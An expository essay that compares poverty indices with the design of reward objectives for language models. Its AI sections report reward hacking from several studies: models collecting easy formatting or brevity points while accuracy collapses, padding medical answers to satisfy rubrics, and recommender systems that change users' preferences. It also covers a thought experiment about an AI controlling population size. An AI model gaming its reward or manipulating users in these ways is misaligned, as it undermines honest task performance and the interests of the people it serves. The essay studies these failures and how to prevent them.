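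### Whose welfare is it?

Hollender and Kraiczy's "voters" are principles that a developer wants a model to follow, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than people. The mathematics is the same as for people, and a reward is clearly bad if it favours a response that is both less helpful and more toxic. But nobody owes fairness to a principle, so the likeness to poverty measurement is only formal, as it is for tasks.

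Even when the voters are human, their welfare may not be at stake. Tan and colleagues argue that people who compare responses for AI companies are usually judging how well each response meets a standard, such as truthfulness, rather than which one they would like for themselves. If one of them disagrees with the rest, she may be wrong, and giving her extra weight would make the reward less accurate.

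A rater who disagrees with the majority may have noticed a harm that the others missed. If most raters are insensitive to a certain kind of abuse, pooling their opinions will teach the model to produce it. Tan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom the harm affects most, partly because it is fairer and partly because they often know more about it. The second reason doesn't apply to a poverty index, because a poorer person's income isn't better evidence about anyone else's.

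The comparison with poverty is most literal when people state what they want for themselves and the model's behaviour then affects them. Many studies don't separate this case from others. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for example, use data in which people chose which patient should receive a kidney. They measure a participant's welfare by how well the model's decisions match her preferences, which leaves out the welfare of the patients, who have much more at stake.

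### Floors for the worst-off

If people's own welfare is what matters, a developer can build protection for the worst-off into the objective. The simplest way is maximin, which makes the welfare of the worst-off person as high as possible. The FGT indices approach maximin as α grows without limit. Maximin can greatly reduce total welfare. Suppose one model would give 99 people 10 units of welfare each and the last person 1, while another would give all 100 people 2. A developer following maximin would choose the second, although total welfare would be 200 instead of 991.

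Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a more flexible alternative called harm-bounded alignment. The developer maximises total welfare but sets a floor for each person:

maximise the sum of wₙUₙ, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n

Here Uₙ is the person's welfare, wₙ her ordinary weight and bₙ her floor. Welfare is zero if the model does only as well for her as choosing at random, and negative if it does worse. With a floor of 1, this rule would choose the first model in the example. Maximin is the special case in which everyone's floor is the highest that can be met.

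When each person has a welfare floor, the best solution is provably the same as maximising total welfare with adjusted weights. Anyone who would otherwise fall below her floor gets extra weight, and everyone else keeps the weight she had. A distribution-sensitive poverty index also favours the worst-off, but its formula fixes the weights in advance, whereas the weights under a floor depend on how difficult each person is to protect. A ministry with a headcount target would give up on the people who are most expensive to help, but a developer using floors has to keep adding weight until even the people who are hardest to protect reach theirs.

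The paper measured how welfare floors would affect average welfare, using the choices of 2,387 people who had compared responses from language models. Ordinary pooled training left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random, and so did maximising total welfare. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of the fall came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

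John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is a classic economic argument against giving the worst-off extra weight. It assumes that a group of people and a planner acting for them all follow the standard rules for rational choice under uncertainty, and that the planner respects unanimous preferences. Harsanyi proved that the planner must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with weights that stay the same across outcomes, so she can't give someone more weight for being badly off. Anyone who favours such priority must reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions, and Tan and colleagues question whether an AI system needs to follow the standard rules for rational choice.

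Floors also require more information than pooled training. A developer has to estimate each person's preferences separately and compare the strength of those preferences on a common scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that their guarantees are only as good as the features used to describe what people care about. The dataset must also record who made each comparison, which pooled training does not need.

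## Does more weight on the worst-off make an objective harder to exploit?

Besides fairness, a developer might favour the lowest scores so that a model can't earn a high total while neglecting part of its job. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training AI agents, describes a reward that added four measures of good behaviour, such as avoiding redundant steps, to a measure of correctness. Points for behaviour are often easier to earn, so the account warns that a model will collect those and "let correctness slide".

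Suppose a developer scores answers for polish and accuracy, and a model starts with 5 on each. Each unit of effort that training moves from accuracy to polish raises polish by 3 and lowers accuracy by 2. If the objective is the sum of the two scores, each unit moved adds 1, so the sum is highest when accuracy reaches zero. The table compares the sum with two objectives that give low scores more weight.

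| Outcome | Polish | Accuracy | Sum | Sum of logarithms | Sum of squared shortfalls from 10 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.22 | 50 |
| Small shift towards polish | 6.2 | 4.2 | 10.4 | 3.26 | 48 |
| Large shift towards polish | 11 | 1 | 12 | 2.40 | 81 |
| Both improve by 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3.58 | 32 |

The sum gives the large shift the same value as an improvement in both scores. The other two objectives rank it below the starting point, and optimising either would move the model only about as far as the small shift. Both are concave rewards, so each further gain in a score adds less than the one before. A concave reward is the negative of a convex loss, so this is the same property that stopped the cash-transfer algorithm from favouring less poor groups.

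The logarithm still allows some bad trade-offs. Doubling one score always makes up for halving the other, so a polish score of 25 would compensate for an accuracy score of 1. With squared shortfalls, raising polish above 10 adds nothing to the objective, so no polish score can compensate for an accuracy score below about 2.9.

### Two ways to bend a reward

Reward models produce scores on an open-ended scale, and developers have to decide how much a point is worth at each level. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a reference response for each request and replace the reward r with

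u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here σ converts the difference in rewards into the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. The transformed reward u rises almost one for one with r when r is well below the reference's reward, but soon flattens out above it.

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards add up to the same total. Their transformed rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of the two probabilities, and that product is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. If the two judgements are independent, the product is the chance that a response beats the reference on both.

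Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with raw and transformed rewards and compared the results using judges not used in training. The transformed rewards did better however far training moved the model from its starting point. The model also used two known tricks less often: formatting answers as lists to seem helpful, and telling people to consult a professional to seem harmless. This is direct evidence about reward hacking, but only for tricks the researchers already knew to look for. Taking the logarithm without a reference suited to each request gave worse results than raw rewards, so where the curve bends also matters.

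Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe how much a person benefits from consuming something. More is always better, each unit adds less than the last, and the value of another unit falls towards zero as consumption grows and rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The researchers, most of them at Google, built the Inada Reward Transformation on this idea:

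IRT(r) = β(r − τ) if r is at or below the threshold τ

IRT(r) = ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ) if r is above it, or ln(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1

The chosen values are β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, so a reward of −3 becomes −6 and a reward of 3 becomes about 1.4. The formula drops the last Inada condition, because a point of reward below the threshold never counts for more than β.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and also used it to build two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and added the helpfulness reward unchanged. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, then compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained on the sum of the untransformed rewards. The win rates below leave out ties.

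| Version | Harmlessness: win rate | Ties | Helpfulness: win rate | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| No extra penalty below the threshold (β = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| No diminishing returns above it (γ = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The judge scored more than half of the comparisons as ties on harmlessness, so the 75% is less impressive than it looks. If each tie counts as half a win, the figure is 61%.

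Removing the diminishing returns made the model somewhat less harmless and somewhat more helpful, so a simple double penalty for harmful answers achieved most of the benefit. Removing the extra penalty produced a model that dodged questions. This is odd, since a smaller penalty for harm should make dodging less attractive. Maura-Rivero and colleagues don't explain it, but they report that results were sensitive to the settings.

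Their evidence on reward hacking consists of examples, and they did not count how often it happened. In one example, the model trained on the plain sum answered a question about hot dog toppings and added a smiley face and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. They also relied on an AI judge from the same family as the model it was judging, so the two may share some preferences.

### Is it the bend or the ceiling?

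Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured reward hacking more directly in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. During training, they tracked the reward model's score and the win rate, which is how often another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the new answers to the original model's. With the raw reward, the score kept rising while the win rate fell almost to zero.

They compared several remedies, including Wang and colleagues' transformation and their own, which uses σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm. Their version always stays between 0 and 1. On a standard benchmark where 50% means no change from the original model, the final win rates, adjusted for answer length, were:

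- 0.1% with the raw reward
- 47.6% with the log-sigmoid
- 67.0% with rewards rescaled between the lowest and highest seen so far
- 70.8% with the plain sigmoid

The log-sigmoid was much better than nothing, but it did not stop the score and the win rate from moving apart.

The ranking doesn't fit well with the idea that low scores need extra weight. When a score is five points below the reference, the log-sigmoid counts another point of reward almost fully, while the plain sigmoid, which is flat at both ends, counts it less than 1% as much. Rescaling gives low scores no extra weight. Both of the better methods keep the reward within fixed limits, so the test supports a ceiling on rewards more clearly than it supports priority for low ones.

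Part of the benefit may come from steadier training. Fu and colleagues used an algorithm with a second network that predicts future rewards, and very large rewards disrupt its predictions. Their method helped less with GRPO, which has no such network. One of their four base models showed no clear collapse even with the raw reward. To check the AI judge, two of the researchers rated 200 answer pairs from a related experiment. They agreed with it about three-quarters of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

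### When the neglected component is right or wrong

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with equal rewards for accuracy, correct formatting and staying within a length limit. Over five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, even though none of the three rewards was faulty.

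Applying a concave function to each reward would not help here if answers are simply marked right or wrong. The function can take only two values when every mark is 0 or 1, so its output is equivalent to the original mark on a different scale.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. In the simplest case, a quick guess always earns the mark for brevity, a full solution earns the mark for correctness with probability ρ, and neither earns both. A rule that treats the two marks alike gives each the same value v, so the guess is worth v and the solution is worth ρv on average. The guess therefore scores higher on average whenever ρ is below 1, whatever curve the developer uses to set v. They also showed that a model trained with an idealised version of GRPO ends up guessing even if it starts out mostly solving problems, and that the same can happen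 when some answers earn both marks.

Concavity can still work when applied to averages. If a developer maximises the logarithm of the model's overall accuracy plus the logarithm of its overall formatting score, a collapse in accuracy sharply lowers the total. Giving more weight to whichever component has the lowest average has a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues tested a rule of that kind, with mixed results. With one model, it raised average accuracy on three maths tests from 37.5% under fixed weights to 43.5%, still below the untrained model's 55.9%. With another training algorithm, it reduced accuracy from 52.5% to 43.0%.

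One likely reason is that the lowest score wasn't the most important one. Before training, the first model followed the required format only 26% of the time, so a rule that favours the worst component would have started with formatting. Yuan and colleagues' own method also gives weight to components that are unstable or have stopped improving, and it reached 60.7% accuracy in mathematics. Fixed weights produced lower accuracy but a higher plain average of accuracy, format and length, at 75 against 67.

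Li and colleagues tested the most extreme way to favour the lowest score by rewarding each answer according to the lower of its two scores. One score was for correctness, and the other was either for brevity or from a deliberately flawed reward for negative answers. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts at a new problem was correct.

| Reward | Small model, brevity | Small model, negative answers | Larger model, brevity | Larger model, negative answers |
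|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14% | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| Correctness only | 48% | 48% | 63% | 63% |
| Average of the two marks | 14% | 3% | 22% | 4% |
| 90% correctness, 10% the other | 20% | 4% | 21% | 62% |
| Lower of the two marks | 14% | 39% | 22% | 5% |
| Other mark counts only if the answer is correct | 45% | 49% | 58% | 63% |

Using the minimum as the objective led to collapse in three of the four settings. When brevity is one of the scores, the minimum gives a long correct solution zero, the same as a wrong one, and rewards only short, correct answers. The models learned to guess, and their guesses were occasionally right.

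Reducing the weight on the second reward was unreliable too. When every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, the attempts differ only in brevity. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which scales that difference up to full size no matter how small the weight was.

The rule in the last row worked in all four settings. A wrong answer earns nothing, a correct answer earns half marks, and a correct answer that also earns the second reward gets full marks. When the second reward was for brevity, the rule shortened solutions by 33% and 44% compared with training on correctness alone. The rule makes one component a condition for the rest, rather than favouring the worst-off component, so someone has to know which component to make the condition. Li and colleagues chose it by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changed the model least. This method selected correctness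 in every setting, but they had designed the other rewards themselves, and a real secondary reward might be harder to tell apart from correctness.

### Grouping the criteria

Developers often train models with a checklist, or rubric, when no simple answer key exists. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this kind of training on medical questions. An AI judge marked each criterion, and the reward was the weighted sum of those marks. Training raised the score for covering the checklist from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the advice to seek care.

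The researchers could see the problem before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Grouping the criteria, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.9 without any change to the criteria's wording. That is about a third of the way back to the untrained model's score. Halving the length limit and changing the weights recovered almost nothing. Adding conditions that cancelled a whole group, such as delaying urgent care, raised the score only slightly further, to 36.8, so the untrained model still scored higher on the physicians' criteria.

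Grouping criteria so that a model gets credit only for meeting all of them gives weight to the weakest criterion, but only in some groups. Suppose a model meets three criteria independently, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. A small gain on the weakest raises the probability of meeting all three by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times that gain, compared with 0.09 times for a gain on either of the others. If all three probabilities are 0.1, the multiplier is 0.01 for each. The objective therefore rewards progress on nearly complete groups much more than progress on groups where every criterion is unlikely to be met, just as a poverty headcount rewards helping people just below the poverty line over helping the poorest.

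### Low scores can be errors

So far we have assumed that the components are worth improving and that their scores are accurate. If scores contain errors, an objective that gives the most weight to the lowest scores also gives the most weight to the largest downward errors.

*Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2026) studies this in anti-poverty programmes. Governments that use a proxy means test usually treat its predictions as exact. Under an objective close to the squared poverty gap, they give the most to households with the lowest predicted incomes. Some of these households are very poor, and others are included because the test underestimated their incomes.

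The remedy is to move each prediction towards the average, moving uncertain predictions further. Suppose incomes follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The poverty line is 10, and the ministry has 2 to spend on three households. A prediction's standard error is the typical size of its error.

| Household | Predicted income | Standard error | Corrected income | Payment if predictions are taken as exact | Payment after correction |
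|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Households A and B have the same predicted income, but the prediction for B is so unreliable that B is probably better off than C. The ministry still raises the incomes of the poorest first, as it does under the squared gap when it knows everyone's income, and the only difference is its estimate of who is poorest.

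Yamin proved that treating predictions as exact is "inadmissible" if their errors follow a bell curve and true average incomes lie within a limited range, meaning that some other rule with the same budget does at least as well whatever the true incomes are, and better in some cases. The objective in the main proof also penalises lifting anyone above the poverty line. The result extends to the ordinary squared gap if the budget is larger than one person's poverty line but may not be enough to end poverty.

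Yamin's practical rule estimates the spread of incomes from the data instead of assuming a bell curve. In simulations using surveys from nine African countries, it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the usual rule with the same budget limit and predictions. It also reduced the average poverty gap by the same amount with 6.7% less spending. The rule takes money from a few households with extreme predictions and spreads it more widely, so it changes who benefits much more than it changes total poverty.

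The correction also did more good than a better prediction method. Yamin measured each rule's improvement as a share of what a policymaker who knew every household's consumption could achieve. The usual rule achieved 14.6%. Predicting consumption with a more flexible machine-learning method raised this to 20.7%. Keeping the original predictions but correcting for their uncertainty raised it to 24.5%.

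### How much can one bad record do?

In the 1990s, the economists Frank Cowell and Maria-Pia Victoria-Feser studied how contaminated data affect measures of poverty and inequality, mainly using the influence function, which measures how far a statistic moves when a small share of the records is wrong. As long as the poverty line stays the same, an error that makes a rich person richer doesn't affect a poverty index, but errors in the lowest incomes can distort it.

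Suppose five people have incomes of 2, 4, 7, 9 and 15, the poverty line is 10, and a surveyor records the poorest person's income as 0.01 instead of 2.

| Index | Correct record | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Poverty gap | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Squared gap | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Watts | 0.60 | 1.66 |
| Prosperity gap, with a standard of 10 | 2.1 | 201 |

The order follows how steeply each index rises near zero income. An FGT index limits each person's contribution, but the Watts index and the prosperity gap do not, so a single record of near-zero income can outweigh all the others.

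The squared gap is still vulnerable to bad data, even though each person's contribution is limited. Imagine a country with a headcount ratio of 0.20 and a squared gap of 0.02. If 1% of its records, scattered at random, falsely list an income of zero, the headcount ratio rises to about 0.21 and the squared gap to about 0.03. Measured severe poverty would rise by half although nobody had become poorer. Extra weight on the poorest always adds some sensitivity to errors like these, even when nobody misreports on purpose.

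Maximin is the most fragile, because it depends entirely on the lowest reading. Suppose one policy gives 100 people a welfare of 5 each and another gives them 4 each. Measurement errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 under the first policy and 0.2 under the second. The lowest of the 100 readings will average about 2.5 under the first policy and 3.5 under the second, so a government following maximin would usually choose the second, although it makes all 100 people worse off. Surveying more people makes the problem worse, since the largest error grows with the number of readings. The average squared shortfall from 10 would be about 26 under the first policy and 36 under the second, so a government minimizing that measure would choose the better policy.

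### Several readings of the same thing

There is one setting where favouring low readings is meant to correct for error. Developers sometimes train several reward models and have each score the same response. If the models disagree, at least one must be wrong, and a training algorithm that searches for high scores will tend to find responses that some of them overrate. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical paper, show that several common ways of combining the scores approximate one formula or are limits of it:

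combined reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

This approaches the average score as β becomes very large and the lowest score as β shrinks to zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the average minus a penalty. The penalty is the variance divided by 2β, so it grows with the disagreement among the scores.

Suppose nine models score a response 8 and one scores it 2. The average is 7.4 and the minimum is 2. The formula gives 7.2 with β = 10, 5.9 with β = 2 and 4.3 with β = 1. If the low score reflects a real problem that the other nine models missed, the minimum is the safest choice. If it's a malfunction, using the minimum means that one faulty model is enough to give a good response a low score. Hahami and colleagues note that the minimum discards all the other information, and they use this to explain earlier findings that it can do worse than the average when there are few models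 or the models make similar mistakes. The variance is also a rough guide, with a typical error of about 71% when there are five models.

### Shapes that resist both failures

The squared shortfall from a fixed target handles both problems well. It is convex, so a large gain in one component can't easily compensate for a collapse in another. Gains beyond the target add nothing, which removes the incentive to pursue the extreme scores that Fu and colleagues found most dangerous. The weight on a low score is also limited if scores can't fall below zero. Where they can, as with most reward models, developers can get a similar limit by making the penalty linear below some point, as the Inada transformation does. An extremely low score can still add a large penalty, so they may also need to set a minimum score.

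Any limit on the weight on the worst-off gives up some priority for people who really are at the bottom. The World Bank's prosperity gap sets a minimum income, so it counts someone recorded as living on five cents a day the same as someone on 25 cents. That is reasonable if most records of five cents are mistakes, but if most are accurate, the measure ignores a serious difference in poverty.

Limiting the weights doesn't remove the need to correct for uncertainty. Yamin's result applies to the squared gap, which is convex and already limits the weights, and the ministry still sent money to the wrong households when it treated predictions as exact. The direction of the correction depends on whether the optimiser selects low or high values. A ministry that selects the lowest predicted incomes will pick too many that are understated, so it should raise the uncertain ones. Developers should instead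 lower uncertain reward estimates, because a training algorithm that selects the highest rewards will pick too many that are overstated.

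## What can be exploited whatever the weights?

A poverty index applies its weights to a particular group of people, using a particular poverty line and the incomes on record. A ministry that can change the group, the line or the records can lower the index whatever the weights are. It can also harm people without affecting the index if somebody else's gain cancels the loss or if the people harmed stay above the line.

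### Who is in the count

Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003) write in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, "If a poor person dies, poverty decreases". Suppose the poorest of the five people with incomes of 2, 4, 7, 9 and 15 dies, with the poverty line at 10.

| Index | All five alive | After the poorest dies | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 0.80 | 0.75 | 6% |
| Poverty gap | 0.36 | 0.25 | 31% |
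| Squared gap | 0.22 | 0.115 | 48% |
| Watts | 0.60 | 0.34 | 42% |

Extra weight on the poorest makes the problem worse, because the death of one of the poorest people removes one of the largest contributions to the index. *FGT Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox* (Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthière, 2013) identifies conditions under which early deaths distort distribution-sensitive indices more than the headcount. How far an index understates poverty in old age depends on how poor the people who died would have been compared with the average survivor.

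The paradox has exceptions, because an index that averages over the population falls only if the person who died contributed more than the average. If the person with 9 had died instead, the squared gap would have risen from 0.22 to 0.27.

A poverty rate can improve during a disaster, even if no one is trying to manipulate it. *Too Young to Die* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2021) gives the example of Botswana during the AIDS epidemic. Between 1990 and 2000, life expectancy there fell from 63.6 to 45.6 years, while the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 33.6% to 29.5%. These figures don't show how much of the fall in poverty came from deaths among the poor, but an official who looked only at the poverty rate would have thought the country was doing better.

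Kanbur and Mukherjee's repair is to keep people who die early in the count. They choose a normal lifespan L, such as 80 years, and include everyone who would be alive today if they had reached it. Each dead person gets a fictitious income. In the simplest version, this is what she earned while alive, people with income y die at age l, and someone with the same income then takes their place. The FGT index becomes

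P = (1/N) × the sum of k × ((z − y)/z)^α over the poor

Here k is L/l rounded up to a whole number, and N is the sum of k over the population. If the person with 2 dies at 40 and everyone else dies at 80, she counts twice and the squared gap is 0.29 instead of 0.22.

The index now depends on two numbers that somebody has to invent. Kanbur and Mukherjee accept that lowering the normal lifespan from 80 to 70 may change which of two populations ranks as poorer. The fictitious income matters too. If it equals what the person earned while alive, an early death leaves the index unchanged, and a lower figure adds a penalty for the death. The correction can reverse real comparisons. When *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy* adds the missing poor back into European data, Estonia has more poverty in old age than Portugal, instead of less. (OLG stands for "overlapping generations",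 a standard kind of economic model.)

Baland and colleagues object to fictitious incomes altogether. They regard dying young as a deprivation in itself, whether or not the person would have been poor. Their index is

(p + γd) / (f + p + d)

where p is the number of poor people, f is the number of living people who aren't poor, and d is the number who have died but would still be below a chosen age. The designer chooses γ, the number of years in poverty that count the same as one year lost to early death.

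A variant uses only the current year's deaths. In 2015, people in the developing world spent 705 million person-years in extreme poverty and lost 402 million person-years of life to early deaths that year. If a year lost is at least as bad as a year in poverty, a measure that leaves out the deaths misses at least 36% of the total. But in this form the index doesn't account for the depth of poverty.

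A government can also lower measured poverty by making poor people leave. Kanbur and Mukherjee tentatively suggest keeping migrants in the index and counting their income as equal to the poverty line while they are away, so that their earnings abroad don't affect it. But this records an expelled poor person as having no shortfall, so expelling her still lowers measured poverty. Using her last income at home would remove that incentive, but it would still count her as poor if she prospered abroad.

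### Pupils who miss the test

A school can keep a weak pupil's score out of its results by making sure she is absent on test day. Figlio, in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, studied 41,803 incidents in which Florida schools suspended two pupils. The two suspensions differed in length in 60% of these incidents, according to Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006).

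Schools punished low-scoring pupils more harshly than high-scoring ones all year, but the gap grew substantially around test time, and only in the tested grades. Figlio compared pupils involved in the same incident, so worse behaviour by low-scoring pupils at that time of year is unlikely to explain the change.

Texas let schools exempt some pupils from its tests, which gave them a more respectable way to raise their results. Berry Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, found a moderate amount of strategic exemption in the 1990s and point out a tension between making allowances for different pupils and preventing manipulation. Abolishing exemptions would remove the exploit, but the state would then judge schools on pupils for whom the test was unsuitable.

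A Florida official told Education Week that excluding weak pupils no longer helped, because the state had based its rewards on improvement since 2002. Rewarding improvement removes the advantage of excluding pupils with low scores, but a school could still gain by excluding those it expected to improve least. A more direct remedy is to require schools to test nearly everyone. The No Child Left Behind Act set a minimum of 95%, so a school could still gain if a few pupils who would have lowered its results were absent.

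### An AI that could choose the population

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers an extreme version of the same problem, in which an AI runs the economy and can control the size of the population. If the AI maximised average welfare, it would prefer a small population, and its methods for reducing it could range from birth control policies to killing people.

Suppose five people have a welfare of 2, 4, 7, 9 and 15. Without the first person, the average rises from 7.4 to 8.75 and the lowest welfare rises from 2 to 4, so an AI that maximised either would have a reason to remove her. Only the total falls, from 37 to 35. But an AI that maximised the total would have a reason to create as many people as possible, even if their lives were barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion".

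Growiec and Prettner combine these objectives in a formula with one parameter for aversion to inequality and another for population size. At any level of inequality aversion, a designer still has to decide how the formula treats births and deaths. She could avoid the decision by having the formula cover a fixed list of people, but the AI would then have no reason to care about anyone born later. Their analysis is a thought experiment about a far more powerful system than any that exists, so it is evidence about the formulas and not about how current models behave.

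### A standard that moves

Britain's main poverty line is 60% of median income, so poverty can fall because people in the middle become poorer. If the five people's incomes are again 2, 4, 7, 9 and 15, the median is 7 and the line is 4.2, so two people are poor. If the person with 7 loses 1, the line falls to 3.6 and only one person is poor. Nobody has gained anything, but the headcount ratio has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, the squared gap from 0.055 to 0.040, and the Watts index from 0.16 to 0.12.

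Similarly, Britain's relative child poverty rate, measured after housing costs, fell by about one percentage point between 2019–20 and 2022–23. IFS researchers attribute this to a fall in real median income while incomes at the bottom stagnated. The government deserves some credit for its cost-of-living payments, but these only made up for falling earnings and benefits among the poorest. Relative child poverty also fell in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, because incomes in the middle grew even more slowly than those at the bottom.

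A line fixed in real terms avoids this. Poverty measured against 60% of the 2010–11 median was about the same in 2022–23 as in 2019–20. But a fixed line gradually stops reflecting ordinary living standards. By 2022–23, the fixed line was £21,800 a year for a couple with two young children, compared with £23,900 for the relative line. A government that relies on a fixed line can take credit for general economic growth even if the poor are falling further behind everyone else.

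### Preferences that an AI can change

The standard also moves for an AI system that serves a person's preferences, because the system may be able to change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommendation system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more.

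Bob's reaction to the first one is worth −100 to the system, and his reaction to each later one is worth +100, so the total after three is +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he was against it at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement of the results counts. Each has a drawback.

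| Whose judgement counts | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please later |
| The person's at the end | The system can change her mind first and get her approval afterwards |
| The person's at the start | The system may hold her to wishes that she has outgrown |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system has no reason to help her develop any further |
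| The person's at each moment, with a ban on influencing her | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's at each moment, with no planning ahead | The system may use tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| The person's in one state of mind that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which one that is |
| The person's in every state of mind she could reach | Often no action except doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

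Judging an AI system by a person's initial wishes is like using a fixed poverty line. Both remove the direct reward for changing the standard, and both become outdated. Carroll and colleagues also show that relying on initial wishes does not always prevent the system from influencing the person. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition will turn him into a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes.

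Each of these examples involves only one person, so weights can't solve the problem. The examples are deliberately simple, and they don't show how often real systems change people's preferences.

### Losses that somebody else's gain conceals

Suppose the poverty line is 10 and three people have incomes of 5, 8 and 20. After taxes and benefits, the same three have 9, 6 and 18. The second person was already poor and has lost a quarter of her income. But the gap index, the squared gap index and the Watts index all fall, because the lowest income has risen from 5 to 6 and the second lowest from 8 to 9. These indices are anonymous, meaning they compare the two lists of incomes without tracking who has which.

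Higgins and Lustig (2016), who give this example in *Can a Poverty-Reducing and Progressive Tax and Transfer System Hurt the Poor?*, call the second person's loss fiscal impoverishment. Someone is fiscally impoverished if taxes and benefits leave her with less than she started with and she ends up below the poverty line. She may have been poor already, or the tax system may have pushed her over the line. If y₀ is her income before taxes and benefits, y₁ her income afterwards and z the line, the condition is

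y₁ < y₀ and y₁ < z

Higgins and Lustig measure these losses by adding up the part of each one that falls below the poverty line. They measure the gains of the poor in the same way. The change in the total poverty gap equals the losses minus the gains. In the example, one person loses 2 and another gains 4, so the total gap falls by 2, from 7 to 5.

In 15 of the 17 developing countries studied, taxes and benefits reduced poverty at every poverty line up to the one used for that country. In 10 of those 15, at least a quarter of the people who were poor after taxes and benefits had paid more in taxes than they received in benefits.

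In Brazil in 2008–09, taxes and benefits reduced the poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points, using a line of $2.50 a day. They also impoverished 5.6% of the population, including 35% of those who were poor afterwards. Some poor people lost a total of $676 million a year while others gained $3.5 billion, so the total poverty gap fell by about $2.8 billion. About 65% of the losers received payments from Bolsa Família, Brazil's main cash programme, but paid more than that in taxes, including many taxes on things they bought.

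Taxes also pay for things that Higgins and Lustig did not count as benefits, such as roads and police. When they scaled Brazil's taxes down to match the benefits they counted, the share of the poor who lost out fell from 35% to 11%. Counting the value of public schools and health care also reduces impoverishment, although in five countries between a quarter and a half of those who lost out are still worse off.

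Giving more weight to the poorest people may do little to reveal losses among the poor. In Ethiopia, taxes and benefits lowered the squared poverty gap, an index weighted this way, even though they made more than 80% of the people who were poor afterwards poorer. The poverty headcount rate was a better warning because it rose from 31.9% to 33.2%, but it didn't show how many people had lost.

The remedy is to report the losses separately. El Salvador and Guatemala reduced their poverty gaps by similar amounts, but for every dollar that poor people gained, others lost 11 cents in El Salvador and 55 cents in Guatemala. Calculating these losses requires each person's income before and after the policy. Statisticians can estimate both incomes from one survey if they know the tax and benefit rules.

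AI developers are better placed, because they can run the same tasks before and after training. If the pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on one task and falls from 0.8 to 0.6 on another, the average rises from 0.65 to 0.75, but a developer who compares the tasks one by one will see the loss on the second.

### Losses above the line

A poverty index that satisfies focus doesn't depend on incomes above the poverty line. In the five-person example, taking 5 from the person with 15 leaves her at the line of 10 and doesn't change any of the usual indices. Many people would approve if the ministry used the money to help the poorest, but the index would be no worse than before if the ministry wasted it.

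In Brazil, the headcount fell for any line up to $2.50 but rose for lines above about $3. Families with children could receive Bolsa Família payments if their income was below about $2.45 a day per person. Families not far above that level were much less likely to receive them but still paid taxes. Someone who judged the system only at $2.50 would have missed much of the harm just above it.

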